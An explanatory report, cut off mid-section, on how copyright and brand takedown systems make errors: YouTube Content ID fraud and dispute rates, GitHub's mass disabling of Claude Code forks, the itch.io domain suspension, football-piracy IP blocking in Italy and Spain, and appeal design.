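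The threat of perjury is weaker still. Goldman says no one has ever been prosecuted for perjury for falsely claiming ownership in a takedown notice. Section 512(f) applies to statements made under section 512, so it doesn't seem to apply to ordinary Content ID claims, which are made under YouTube's own rules. Prosecutors stopped MediaMuv using wire fraud and money laundering laws. They could trace a company, bank transfers and $23 million, evidence that an uploader with one missing video doesn't have.

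### What restricted access prevents

YouTube relies more on keeping false claimants away from its more powerful tools than on punishing them. Anyone can use the public webform, but only users who have already made a valid takedown request can use the Copyright Match Tool. Content ID applicants must also show that they have the staff to manage it.

YouTube publishes what happens to requests made with each of its removal tools. For July to December 2023 the figures were:

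| Tool | Removed | Likely false ownership claim | Otherwise invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public webform | 86.30% | 6.17% | 6.48% |
| Copyright Match Tool | 94.93% | 0.96% | 4.04% |
| Enterprise Webform (limited access) | 98.60% | 0.00% | 1.34% |

Likely false ownership claims made up 8.6% of removal requests sent through YouTube's public form when the figures were first published, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals*. TorrentFreak reports that the share was still over 6% in 2025, more than ten times the rate for the other removal tools.

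In 2025, uploaders disputed 9.9% of webform removals by sending about 267,000 counter-notices, which implies about 2.7 million removals. If YouTube granted 86% of requests, as it did in late 2023, people asked it to remove about 3.1 million videos, and about 190,000 of those requests were likely false ownership claims. YouTube says it closes tens of thousands of accounts a year for trying to abuse its copyright tools.

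So the case for restricting access to Content ID is strong. If it were open to everyone, some of the people behind those 190,000 requests would presumably use it, and they could do far more damage with a single reference file.

The figures are weaker evidence that the restricted tools are free of abuse, because they count only requests that YouTube's reviewers recognised as abusive and rejected. YouTube granted Media Nov's request, so it was presumably counted as an ordinary removal. The Enterprise Webform's rate of 0.00% means that reviewers rejected almost no requests as abusive, but that may be because there was almost no abuse or because they trusted the senders. The Copyright Match Tool also leaves less room for lying, since it looks for copies of videos that the user uploaded first.

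The comparison excludes Content ID because it makes claims rather than removal requests. If one in 10,000 of its 2.5 billion claims in 2025 falsely asserted ownership, that would be 250,000 false claims, probably more than reviewers caught on the public form. Nobody outside YouTube knows the real rate, but the MediaMuv case shows that it isn't zero, and that one fraud in the restricted tier can go on for years and affect tens of thousands of songs.

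MediaMuv gained access to Content ID because YouTube screens only the company that applies, and that company may then act for clients YouTube has never examined. Graceware benefited from the same arrangement at Ukie, because platforms that received the notices saw the name of a national trade body rather than that of a company with a misspelled entry in the membership list and a dead website. YouTube could hold intermediaries responsible for their clients by withdrawing access from those that submit false claims. It already reviews whether partners still need Content ID, and can move them to a weaker tool.

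Restrictions on access to Content ID hurt small creators. In 2025, 295,531 rights holders used the webform, while Content ID had 4,454 active users. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that many others want access to Content ID and can't get it. A musician without access may have to find copies by hand and report them through the webform, which has the worst record of fraud. Meanwhile, a false claimant who gets access through an intermediary can collect money from those copies automatically.

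Creators are also in a weak position when somebody else claims their work. *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* (2024) analysed 135 videos in which YouTube creators discussed copyright enforcement. The creators complained of false claims that ignored fair use or were made with ulterior motives, and blamed other creators, media companies and YouTube itself. The study shows that creators use public complaints to pressure YouTube. This works best for creators who already have an audience. The study can't show how common false claims are, because people who make videos about copyright claims are likely to be unusually angry about them.

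Small musicians can get around the restrictions by having a distributor manage Content ID for them. MediaMuv used the same kind of route. YouTube could make distributors verify every new client's ownership before claiming anything, but checking costs about the same for a song that earns $10 a month as for a hit. If the checks cost more than a distributor's share of the revenue, the distributor would have good reason to turn away the honest musicians who earn least.

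## How one complaint removes far more than its target

A correct copyright complaint about one copy can take down thousands of things that infringe nothing. This happens when whoever acts on the complaint can't remove only that copy, or doesn't try to.

Companies that enforce copyright complaints differ in how precisely they can remove material. YouTube can mute one song and leave the rest of a video alone. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, can't disable a single file, so it has to disable the whole repository, the folder that holds a project and its history. A domain registrar, the company through which a website rents its name, can only switch the name on or off, which affects every page on the site. When an internet provider blocks an IP address (the number computers use to find a server), its customers lose access to every website at that address, which may be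 one or many thousands.

Suppose a provider blocks an IP address that hosts one pirate site and 999 lawful ones. The complaint was correct, but 99.9% of the blocked sites were lawful. Software that was better at recognising pirate sites wouldn't have kept the lawful ones online.

### One notice and 8,100 repositories

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, accidentally included the source code of its programming tool Claude Code in an update to the tool. The leak contained 512,000 lines of code, according to *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026). Within hours people had copied the code to GitHub.

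GitHub users can fork a repository, which means making their own copy of it, to suggest changes to the original or start their own version. GitHub keeps each fork linked to its parent, so a popular project ends up at the centre of a network of thousands of repositories owned by different people.

Late that day Anthropic's side sent GitHub a takedown notice. Ars Technica's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks* reports that the notice named one repository containing the leaked code and nearly 100 of its forks. GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories in response to this single notice, not 8,100 separate notices as the title of Jenkins's article suggests.

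According to GitHub's DMCA guide, disabling a parent repository doesn't automatically disable its forks, because their owners may have changed them or may be using the code lawfully. GitHub doesn't investigate forks itself, and expects the claimant to check them and list the ones that infringe. But it makes an exception for networks of more than 100 repositories, which it considers hard to review in full. It may disable the whole network if the claimant has reviewed a "representative number" of forks and swears to a belief that the network's forks, or most of them, infringe as much as the parent does.

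GitHub attached a note to the notice explaining that it had acted on the entire network because the sender had made this allegation. The allegation was wrong for many repositories. Many of the disabled repositories were forks of Anthropic's official Claude Code repository, which is public so that people can report bugs and propose fixes. The repository with the leaked code was probably linked to the official one, which would have put both sets of forks in a single network.

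PiunikaWeb (2026) describes some of the developers affected. One, known as Theo, had a fork whose only change was an edit to a skill, a set of instructions for the tool. Another, Daniel San, had a fork containing skills, examples and documentation. GitHub normally gives a user about one business day to delete the offending files before it disables a repository. It skips that step when the complainant alleges that the entire repository infringes, as happened here, so these developers had no chance to point out the mistake before GitHub disabled their forks.

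Jenkins reports that within hours Anthropic narrowed the request to one repository and 96 forks, which let GitHub restore the others. According to Ars Technica, Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, wrote that the wider takedown was not intentional, and a colleague, Thariq Shihipar, blamed "a communication mistake".

Neither of them explained what the mistake was, but an earlier notice suggests one possibility. In March 2025 Anthropic had asked GitHub to remove another copy of Claude Code's source. That notice (GitHub, 2025) contains the same sentence about a representative number of forks, which ends in a colon and introduces a list of fewer than 200. A lawyer could easily take the sentence to refer to the listed forks, but GitHub took it to refer to the whole network and disabled 438 repositories. If the 2026 notice had the same layout, its sender may have thought GitHub would disable only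 the forks on the list. That is a guess, though it would fit with Anthropic later asking GitHub to keep to the list.

Both companies could have prevented the damage. Anthropic knew that it had a public repository with many forks. GitHub knew which repositories were in the network and when each had last changed. A fork last changed before 31 March could not contain code that leaked that day, and a program could have checked the dates in minutes.

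A random sample would also have exposed the problem. GitHub doesn't specify how many forks a claimant must look at or how to choose them. If only a fifth of the network had been lawful, there would have been about a 1% chance that 20 randomly chosen forks all infringed. But a claimant searching for leaked code naturally looks at the forks that contain it, and those aren't representative of the network.

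GitHub once treated forks even more crudely, automatically disabling every fork when it disabled a parent repository. GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* announced the end of that practice. From then on, claimants had to investigate and report each fork explicitly, and GitHub would split a network to spare any fork the notice didn't name. The announcement mentions no exception for large networks. Under that policy, GitHub would have disabled only the 97 or so repositories that Anthropic's notice named.

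Under the stricter policy, new forks of a leaked project can appear while the claimant is still making the list, and each one left off stays up. The current guide partly addresses this with a narrower rule. If the claimant has named every fork that exists when it sends the notice, GitHub also disables any created between the notice and the takedown, since these very likely hold the same content. GitHub applied this rule to a second Anthropic notice in March 2025, which covered 15 repositories (GitHub, 2025).

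A few large fork networks can dominate GitHub's statistics. In the second half of 2023, GitHub processed 964 notices and took down 6,358 projects, between six and seven per notice. In the next six months, the number of notices barely rose, but the number of projects almost tripled to 18,472. GitHub's *The nuances and challenges of moderating a code collaboration platform* attributes the jump largely to a single takedown. TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims* puts the totals for 2025 at 2,661 notices and 47,228 affected repositories. Anthropic's one notice disabled about a sixth as many repositories in an evening.

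The takedown didn't contain the leak either. Developer Sigrid Jin used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to rewrite the core of Claude Code in another programming language overnight. The rewrite, Claw-Code, collected 100,000 bookmarks on GitHub, and Jenkins found it still online a month later. Whether it infringes is an open legal question, but it wasn't a fork, so no takedown of a fork network could have removed it.

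### A fan page and a whole domain

Itch.io hosts more than 200,000 games by independent developers. In December 2024, a complaint about one page took the whole site offline. The complaint concerned phishing and brand protection, not copyright, so the DMCA's notice and counter-notice procedure didn't apply. But it came from an enforcement vendor, the same kind of sender as in copyright takedowns.

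The vendor, BrandShield, worked for Funko, which makes collectable figurines. An itch.io user had made a fan page for the video game *Funko Fusion*, with screenshots and links to the official site. BrandShield found the page with its AI-driven software and, according to Techdirt's *IP Slapstick*, reported it for "fraud and phishing". Phishing means impersonating a company to steal passwords or money, and nothing in the press coverage suggests that the page did that.

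BrandShield sent separate reports to itch.io's host, Linode, and its domain registrar, iwantmyname. Leaf Corcoran, itch.io's founder, removed the page and disabled the user's account. In a statement quoted by Aftermath, the site said he did this "because it's not worth fighting stuff like that". He says he told both companies. Linode confirmed and closed the case, but iwantmyname didn't respond. About five days later, he got an alert that the site was down and found the domain listed as suspended in the registrar's control panel.

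Video Games Chronicle's *Funko and BrandShield say it wasn't their fault itch.io was taken offline* (2024) reports each party's account. Corcoran assumes that an automatic system disabled the domain after a set number of days because nobody at the registrar had closed the ticket. Funko said its partner, BrandShield, had found a page imitating the game's official website and had asked for the removal of that page only. BrandShield likewise said that it had requested a takedown of the URL, not the domain, and that the service providers had decided to take down the site. It also insisted in an email to Gizmodo that its AI had correctly identified infringing content.

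Slashdot's *Protecting 'Funko' Brand, AI-Powered 'BrandShield' Knocks Offline After Questionable Registrar Communications* reports that the registrar's owner later told Corcoran his reply had never arrived. They may both be telling the truth, if the email went astray. Even without the email, the registrar could have seen that the page was gone by opening the reported address before suspending the domain. Corcoran also says he got no final warning.

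BrandShield's defence is weaker than it looks. It may well have asked for the removal of only one URL, but it sent the request to a registrar, which can't remove individual URLs. A registrar can pass on a complaint or suspend the whole domain, and labelling the page as phishing made suspension more likely. Corcoran believes that BrandShield chose the label to get a faster reaction than a copyright or trademark complaint would. Nobody has shown that, and a careless choice from a menu would have had the same effect. BrandShield's chief executive told The Verge that after the software reports a problem, the company's own threat hunters and lawyers decide what to do. If so, a person chose or at least approved the label.

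The site came back on the morning of 9 December, after around eight hours offline, according to TechPowerUp. Corcoran had emailed the registrar overnight and got no answer, so he complained on social media. BrandShield advertises a success rate of over 98% in removing brand impersonations. The fan page presumably counts as a success, since it was gone within days, but the rate doesn't account for the 200,000 games that went offline too.

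Each company had a piece of information that would have prevented the outage. BrandShield could see that the page linked to Funko's own site, Linode knew the page was gone, and the registrar knew it was about to suspend an entire domain. None of them was responsible for putting this information together, and the same thing could happen just as easily with AI agents sharing a task.

### Football matches and shared addresses

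Stopping a pirated football stream is useful only during the match. Ordinary takedown notices are too slow for that, so rights holders in Italy and Spain have internet providers block the streams instead.

In Italy's Piracy Shield system, a rights holder enters an IP address or domain name in an online portal, and the communications regulator, AGCOM, can then order internet providers to block it, as EuroISPA's *Piracy Shield* (2025) explains. The providers have 30 minutes from the report to do so. Sommese's *Disrupting the Internet in the name of copyright* says the 2023 law behind the system covered addresses and domains whose sole activity was illegal football streaming. If applied strictly, that condition would protect every lawful site that shares an address with a pirate site. But applying it requires someone to check which other sites use the address, and 30 minutes leaves little time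 for that.

*90th Minute*, by Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues, is the first independent study of the effects. The team reconstructed the list of blocks because there was no clear public account of them. In June 2025, 10,918 IP addresses were blocked. *Live-Event Blocking at Scale*, a summary by team member Prado, reports that this cut off 6,712 domains completely and 402 partly. Some of those were presumably pirate sites or unused names. The team estimates that hundreds of legitimate services were affected.

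Spain's football league, LaLiga, has had addresses blocked on match days since early 2025. It relies on a single court judgment and chooses the addresses with limited oversight, according to Disruptive Competition Project's *Repeating Failure*, which presents the technology industry's view. Blocking has done much more damage in Spain because of the kind of addresses involved.

Cloudflare, a company that speeds up websites and shields them from attacks, serves large numbers of customers from the same few IP addresses. Alissa Starzak, a Cloudflare executive, said in TechRadar's *La Liga's war on piracy is breaking the internet in Spain* that some addresses serve hundreds of thousands of domains, or even millions. If one of those sites streams football illegally and an internet provider blocks its address, the provider's customers can't reach the other sites at that address either.

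The best measurements are in *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain*, by the Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), a non-profit that measures internet censorship. OONI looked up the IP addresses of 9.2 million popular domains and compared connections from Spanish networks with connections from Frankfurt between 1 January and 1 June 2026. About 554,500 of the domains (6%), including those of Amnesty International and Greenpeace, were unreachable at least once during a match (OONI, 2026).

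The blocks affected 7,441 addresses at 36 companies, but very unevenly. The last column of this table divides the counts that The Next Web (2026) reports:

| Where the domains were hosted | Blocked addresses | Affected domains | Domains per address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 2,218 | 501,305 | about 226 |
| One Squarespace address | 1 | 18,592 | 18,592 |
| Everywhere else | 5,222 | about 34,600 | about 7 |

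Even within Cloudflare, blocked addresses varied widely around the average. On a match day, blocking 4 to 20 addresses could cut off more than 400,000 domains. A handful of blocks therefore did nearly all the harm to anyone else. This agrees with older research on other kinds of blocking. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) examined security companies' lists of suspicious addresses and found that almost half the addresses hosted only one domain, while fewer than 10% hosted more than 100.

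It also explains why Spain's blocks cut off about 75 domains for each blocked address, while Italy's cut off an average of less than one. The two studies counted differently, so the comparison is rough, but the counting alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

OONI's total counts domains, not visitors, and probably nobody in Spain was trying to reach many of the half-million sites during a match. It also includes domains that only a single network blocked once. Coinerella's *First, You Got To Get Mad* points out that Cloudflare, which is fighting the blocks in court, sponsored part of the work, although OONI states that its findings are its own. Still, the timing is hard to dismiss, because the outages started when matches kicked off and stopped when they ended.

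In Spain, blocks lift automatically after about the length of a football match, but sites can be blocked again during the next one. Italian blocks don't end automatically. APNIC's *An Italian case study* (2025) recommends that they expire after a fixed time and that owners of lawful sites have a simpler way to get unblocked.

LaLiga was in the best position to prevent the damage. OONI found the other sites at a blocked address by looking up public records, and LaLiga could do the same before a match and leave out the few addresses that thousands of sites share. The court could have required LaLiga to do this. The internet providers are following an order, and the owner of a small online shop may learn of the block only when Spanish customers complain. According to TorrentFreak's *DDoS Guard*, Cloudflare told the US government in late 2025 that Spanish courts let rights holders obtain overbroad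 orders. The article also quotes a representative of another affected company, who complains that LaLiga is turning into a private regulator.

Sports leagues have a serious case for blocking despite its side effects, because they sell live matches and removing a stream after the match is too late to prevent the harm. The Sports Rights Owners Coalition, which represents more than 50 sports bodies, calls piracy an "existential threat to sport itself" (quoted in News Media Coalition's *Spain's Football League Deploys Court-Ordered IP Blocks to Combat Piracy*). Pirates can switch to a new domain name within minutes, which makes blocking names alone less effective. But the Italian study found that they also get around address blocks by leasing new addresses or using IPv6, a newer address system that Piracy Shield didn't filter. *The Benefits and Costs of Website-Blocking Legislation* (Marcus,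 Bogucki and Griffith, 2026) concluded that blocking laws across the EU carry a substantial risk of harmful side effects and arguably fail to achieve their purpose.

### Who chooses the unit

Technical limits partly explain these outages, since a registrar can't delete a single page. But in every case somebody had a narrower option. GitHub had already built a way to split a network and spare the forks that nobody had named. BrandShield could have written to itch.io, which removed the page as soon as it heard. Internet providers can block a domain name instead of an address, and the Italian researchers recommend trying that first. Cloudflare can cut off one customer without affecting the others at the same address, so a complaint to Cloudflare is much narrower than an order to a provider, provided that Cloudflare acts on it in time.

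The claimant often chooses the unit, then, by choosing whom to complain to and in what words. It has little reason to choose a small one. If n is the number of lawful items that share a unit with the target, h what each loses per hour and t the number of hours until somebody reverses the mistake, the damage to bystanders is

n × h × t

and the claimant normally pays none of it. Suppose each of the 400,000 domains that a Spanish match day can cut off loses an average of one cent an hour. A two-hour block would cost their owners $8,000 in total. At a dollar an hour it would cost them $800,000. LaLiga doesn't have to know which figure is nearer the truth, because neither appears in its accounts.

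The company that carries out the remedy could take n into account, but fear of liability usually leads it to remove the material. GitHub has set the opposite default for at least some complaints. When a claimant alleges that a project breaks a digital lock, rather than that it copies code, GitHub's lawyers and engineers review the claim and try to contact the developer before disabling anything. If they can't tell whether the claim is valid, they leave the project up. TorrentFreak notes that this is expensive, and GitHub could hardly do it for every repository in a network of 8,100. But it could review every notice that would disable more than, say, 1,000 repositories at once. There seem to be very few such notices, and they account for a large share of the damage.

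## How appeals work and how much error they catch

Automated enforcement depends on the people it affects to report its mistakes. Content ID can claim a video without anyone watching it, and the claim normally stays unless the uploader objects. Appeals therefore have to catch most of the errors caused by bad matches, bad ownership records and false claimants. In 2025 uploaders objected to about one claim in 200 and won roughly two-thirds of those disputes.

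### From a dispute to a lawsuit

Suppose a woman uploads a wedding video with a song she has licensed, and Content ID claims the video anyway. Her first step is to file a dispute, which goes to the claimant. The claimant then has 30 days to release the claim, reinstate it or file a formal takedown notice, according to YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim*. If the claimant does nothing, the claim expires.

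If the claimant reinstates the claim, the uploader can appeal, though some users have to verify their account first. To maintain the claim, the claimant must then file a takedown notice within seven days. If the notice is valid, YouTube removes the video and puts a strike on the uploader's channel, even if the original claim only took the advertising revenue. She can reply with a counter-notice, and YouTube then restores the video unless the claimant starts legal action.

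| Step | Who decides | Time limit | What the uploader risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute | The claimant | 30 days | A takedown notice and a strike |
| Appeal | The claimant | 7 days | A takedown notice and a strike |
| Counter-notice | YouTube checks it, then the claimant chooses whether to sue | 10 business days | A lawsuit, and the claimant learns her name and address |
| Legal action | A court or tribunal | None | Damages and legal costs |

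If the claimant uses all the time allowed, the first three steps take just over seven weeks, not counting the uploader's response time. YouTube shortened the appeal stage from 30 days to seven in July 2022 (Tubefilter, 2022). An uploader whose video is blocked can skip the dispute and start with an appeal. This saves up to 30 days, but YouTube's *Appeal a Content ID claim* warns that a claimant who rejects the appeal can go straight to a takedown notice.

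YouTube says it lets the claimant decide both the dispute and the appeal because YouTube doesn't know who has licensed what and can't determine fair use. The claimant does at least know its own licences, but it has an interest in the outcome. The main difference between the two decisions is that rejecting a dispute commits the claimant to nothing, while rejecting an appeal requires it to sign a legal notice that could later expose it to a lawsuit.

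The counter-notice is the first step at which the claimant can't simply overrule the uploader. It is also the most intimidating step, because the DMCA requires a sworn statement and personal details. YouTube must forward the counter-notice to the claimant, including her name and address. YouTube's *Submit a copyright counter notification* says that if she wants to keep those details private, a lawyer can file for her, which costs money.

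YouTube forwards a counter-notice only if the uploader has clearly explained her right to use the material, and Samantha Shokin's two counter-notices failed on this point. According to YouTube's *Respond to a counter notification*, the claimant can then keep the video down by filing a lawsuit or, if the uploader lives in the United States, a case before the Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal at the U.S. Copyright Office. If the uploader gives up instead, the strike expires after 90 days, provided she completes YouTube's online copyright course, but the video stays down.

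### Where the money goes in the meantime

Most claims take revenue, so many uploaders care most about who has the money during a dispute. Until November 2016, disputed videos earned nothing. Tubefilter (2016) reported that YouTube then began to keep running ads on these videos if both sides wanted them, and to hold the income until one side won.

The amount of revenue held depends on how quickly the uploader acts. According to YouTube's *Monetization during Content ID disputes*, YouTube holds all revenue since the claim began if the uploader disputes it within five days, and otherwise only revenue from the day of the dispute onward. If a video earns $50 a day and its owner disputes the claim after two weeks, the claimant gets about $700 even if the claim was wrong. The same five-day limit applies after the claimant rejects the dispute.

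YouTube chose a five-day deadline because most disputes arrived within that time. The deadline suits people who check their channels often and probably have an income to protect. Someone who uploads a recital once a year is more likely to miss it, although she usually has less to lose.

### What it means to win a dispute

TorrentFreak reports that uploaders disputed 12,840,608 claims in 2025, or 0.51% of the total. They won 67.42% of those disputes, about 8.7 million, down from 70% in 2024. Uploaders who appealed a rejected dispute won 75% of the time. Only 10,698 claims, about one in 1,200 of those disputed, reached the stage at which the claimant had to sue or let the video return. Fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit, so courts received at most 106 cases from 2.5 billion claims.

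When an uploader wins a dispute, it usually doesn't mean that anyone agreed with them. YouTube counts a dispute as resolved for the uploader if the claimant releases the claim or lets it expire, according to its *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* (2021). It doesn't publish how many disputes end each way. The only detailed count comes from Berkowitz's study of just 29 disputed claims, cited by Arnórsson and colleagues, in which claimants released eight and let the other 21 expire.

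An expired claim may have been wrong, or it may have been valid but on a video that earned too little to be worth the claimant's time. Some of the 8.7 million wins therefore probably went to infringing videos. Plagiarism Today's *7 Takeaways from YouTube’s Copyright Transparency Report* also questions whether a 30-day wait should count as a win. But it fairly concludes that claimants don't automatically reject every dispute, contrary to what many uploaders believe.

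A claimant's rejection of a dispute is even weaker evidence about whether a claim is valid than its silence. Uploaders won three-quarters of appeals, even though in every appeal of a reinstated claim the claimant had just declared that claim valid. Uploaders who appeal presumably have the best cases, so claimants may have been right about many of those who gave up. Still, a large share of rejections are evidently not upheld once the claimant has to issue a legal notice in its own name.

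A successful dispute also resolves only one claim on one video. If the claim arose because a news channel's reference file contained NASA footage, everyone else who used that footage has to file their own dispute until somebody corrects the file.

### Why few disputes don't mean few errors

YouTube regularly reports that uploaders dispute fewer than 1% of Content ID claims. This low rate doesn't mean that the other 99% are correct unless people who get a wrong claim nearly always dispute it.

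The earlier example, based on the upload audit, assumes that 50 of 1,000 uploads are lawful. In that example, Content ID makes about 23 wrong claims and 523 right ones, so only 4% of its claims are wrong, but they affect nearly half of the lawful uploads. If one in eight of the wrongly claimed uploaders files a dispute and nobody else does, there are about three disputes, or 0.5% of claims, almost the same as YouTube's actual dispute rate.

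The dispute rate would also be 0.5% if Content ID hardly ever made a mistake and uploaders disputed every wrong claim, so the rate can't distinguish between these two situations. The table shows how much the estimate of Content ID's errors depends on uploaders' willingness to dispute wrong claims. It assumes that every dispute uploaders won in 2025 involved a wrong claim and every dispute they lost involved a correct one.

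| Wrongly claimed uploaders who dispute | Share of all claims that were wrong | Wrong claims in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.35% | 8.7 million |
| Half | 0.7% | 17 million |
| One in ten | 3.5% | 87 million |
| One in fifty | 17% | 433 million |

A Wolters Kluwer legal blog made a similar argument in December 2021 about YouTube's first transparency report. Uploaders had disputed 3.7 million claims in six months and won 60% of the disputes, so the blog counted at least 2.2 million unjustified claims and said the real number was probably much higher. "At least" is a little too strong, because the 60% includes claims that expired, and some of those may have been valid. The argument for a higher number is sound, though, because the figures leave out uploaders who never disputed a claim.

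Uploaders are much more willing to contest enforcement when they have more to lose. In 2025, they contested 9.9% of removals made through YouTube's public webform, about 19 times the rate for Content ID claims. A removal takes the video offline and brings a strike, whereas a typical Content ID claim leaves the video up and takes some of its advertising income. The webform also attracts more fraud, which must explain part of the gap.

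Dispute rates are also a poor way to compare people with software. In 2024 uploaders disputed 1.13% of manual Content ID claims and 0.54% of automated ones, and TorrentFreak suggests that human intervention triggers more complaints. People may make worse claims, but they also use the manual tool on videos the software missed, which probably include more short clips and borderline uses. Those would produce more disputes even if the people were careful.

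### Why people don't complain

Some people don't complain because nobody tells them their material has been removed. In a Dutch test from 2004, a researcher put a public domain text from 1871 by Multatuli, one of the country's best-known authors, on websites at ten hosting companies. A fictitious rights holder then demanded its removal. Seven companies complied, some without telling the website's owner. *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement* (Fiala and Husovec, 2022) cites this test along with several studies in which fewer than 1% of removals drew a counter-notice.

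They suggest four reasons why people who do know about a removal might accept it. People may not think the material is worth the trouble of complaining. They may assume that the platform and the claimant know the law better than they do. They may expect to lose, because the platform has more to fear from keeping the material than from removing it. Or they may worry about retaliation, for example that the platform's algorithm will quietly show their work to fewer people.

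Fiala and Husovec ran a laboratory test of the third reason, that people don't complain because complaining is futile. If that is right, people should complain when someone independent can overrule the platform and make it pay.

### A laboratory test of an outside appeal

In the experiment, 148 students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands played a game in pairs. One player acted as the platform and the other as the creator, although the instructions called them only A and B. In each round the platform looked at a maze for 15 seconds and had to say whether there was a way through. "Yes" stood for taking material down and "no" for keeping it up. Half the mazes had a solution, so a takedown was justified in half the cases. The creator had 30 seconds to study the same maze, to reflect that creators usually know their material better than the platform does.

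Both players started each round with 10 tokens, worth two euros. The payments copied the incentives in real takedown systems:

- A takedown cost the creator 4 tokens, whether or not it was correct.
- A wrong takedown cost the platform nothing. Each time it wrongly kept something up, it added ten percentage points to its risk of losing everything it had earned in that set of five rounds.
- The creator could send a counter-notice for 2 tokens. It had a 25% chance of taking effect, in which case the platform lost a token unless it changed its decision.

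On these terms, filing a counter-notice always lost the creator tokens on average. Filing cost 2 tokens, and even if the platform always gave in, the creator would recover 4 tokens only a quarter of the time, an average of 1.

All the students played 15 rounds this way. About half then played 15 more under the same rules, while the others got access to an outside dispute body. If a counter-notice had failed, the creator could pay 5 tokens to have this body decide the case, which it always did correctly. A creator who won got the takedown reversed and 8 tokens in compensation, and the platform had to cover the fee and further costs. Going through both steps cost a creator 7 tokens, which were lost if the complaint failed, while winning left the creator 5 tokens better off than staying silent. If we ignore the small chance that the platform would give in earlier, creators could expect to gain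 from complaining only if they were at least 58% sure of being right.

These are the results from the last 15 rounds:

| | No outside body | Outside body |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong takedowns, as a share of first decisions | 30% | 19% |
| Material wrongly kept up, as a share of first decisions | 12% | 18% |
| Takedowns that creators challenged | 12% | 44% |
| Cases with the correct final outcome | 58% | 75% |
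| Platform's average tokens per round | 9.44 | 8.22 |
| Creator's average tokens per round | 7.24 | 8.19 |

Without the outside body, the players learned to behave much like real platforms and uploaders. As platforms gained experience, their error rate rose from 28% of decisions to 42%, because they increasingly took things down to be safe. Creators challenged 20% of takedowns in the first half of the session and 12% in the second. Platforms reversed a decision only once in the second half.

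Creators appealed to the outside body in 90 of the 97 cases where they could, and won 58 of those appeals. Before the body ruled, the error rate was already 36%, against 42% for players without one, though a gap that small could be due to chance. The rulings then lowered it to 25%, which is about two-thirds of the total improvement. The platforms' first decisions improved only for easy mazes, where the share they judged correctly rose from 61% to 74%. For hard mazes it stayed at about 55%. When mistakes become more expensive, a platform that can't work out the answer in 15 seconds still makes about as many, but they are split about evenly between wrongly removing content and wrongly leaving it up, instead of being mostly wrong removals.

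The design guaranteed some of this success. The outside body never made a mistake, so it decided every complaint correctly, and the rise to 75% is weak evidence of how a real panel would perform. The creators' behavior is more informative. They mostly complained about takedowns that were wrong, even though they were playing for small sums and could have complained regardless of merit in the hope of winning. They also kept complaining about hard mazes, though less often than about easy ones.

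Nobody in the game could receive a strike, be sued or have to reveal a home address, all of which discourage real uploaders from appealing. The game also had no claimant, only a platform that had received a complaint. Content ID would need a different version of the fee, because its claimants reject disputes themselves. The equivalent rule would make a claimant reimburse the uploader and pay for the review whenever it insists on a claim that an independent body finds wrong. At present, a claimant who insists on a wrong claim and later backs down pays nothing.

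Fiala and Husovec warn against setting the charge too high. A platform that feared the outside body more than a lawsuit would start leaving infringing material up. Claimants facing too high a charge might also abandon good claims on small videos.

### Keeping lawful uploads online in the first place

Even when an appeal reverses a block, the video has already been missing for days. European law is meant to prevent some of these blocks. But to escape liability under Article 17 of the EU's copyright directive, a platform must, among other things, try to keep out specific works that owners have identified (Dergacheva, 2023, *Mandate to overblock*). Keeping them out is hard without a filter.

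According to SCL's *Court of Justice dismisses Polish Government’s action against Article 17*, the directive also requires national law to let users upload material for purposes such as parody and pastiche, and requires platforms to tell users they may do this.

Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the filtering duty, arguing that it threatened free expression. The court refused on 26 April 2022 and observed that no good alternative to automatic recognition seemed to exist, as The IPKat's *What does the CJEU judgment in the Polish challenge to Article 17* (2022) notes. But the court also said that a filter is incompatible with freedom of expression if it might not adequately separate lawful from unlawful material, and so could block lawful uploads, in a passage reproduced in Computer Law Review International's *Court of Justice of the EU*.

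Read literally, that would rule out nearly every copyright filter in use. A matcher can't recognise a parody, and IPPT's *CJEU* (2022) reports that the court acknowledged that whether an upload is lawful can depend on exceptions that vary between member states. The practical way to reconcile the two halves of the ruling is to let software block only obvious infringements and leave doubtful uploads online until someone has reviewed them. Advocate General Saugmandsgaard Øe, the court's adviser on the case, had proposed a limit of this kind. Such a limit would help less with the more than 90% of Content ID claims that take revenue, because the court was concerned with blocking.

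Germany had already translated the idea into numbers. Its parliament passed a law on platforms' copyright liability in May 2021, as *Coming into Force, not Coming into Effect* recounts, and the German federal government set 1 August 2021 as the date for the platform rules to start. The law presumes that an upload is lawful if it uses less than half of someone else's work, combines it with other material, and stays within a small limit:

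- 15 seconds of film or sound
- 160 characters of text
- 125 kilobytes of a picture

The limits apply only to uploads that earn little or nothing. An uploader who uses a longer extract can get the same presumption by marking it as a permitted use, such as a quotation or parody. In either case, the platform must deal with any complaint within a week and keep the upload online until it has done so.

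The German rule makes the claimant wait instead of the uploader. It would have helped in a case like the New York law school's panel on music copying, where the speakers played short clips to illustrate a point. Software can apply the rule easily because it already measures the length of a match. But length is a crude guide to lawfulness. A football goal fits into 15 seconds, and the league that sold the broadcast rights will consider a clip of it harmful. German law partly deals with this by letting trusted rights holders get an immediate block if a person has checked the upload and the commercial damage is serious.

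The thresholds do little for uploaders who face claims because of bad ownership data. James Rhodes played Bach for much longer than 15 seconds, and NASA's 13-minute video consisted entirely of its own pictures, so neither was quoting anyone. A check on the claimant's rights before the claim takes effect, or a quick and independent appeal afterwards, would help them more.

### People in the appeal process

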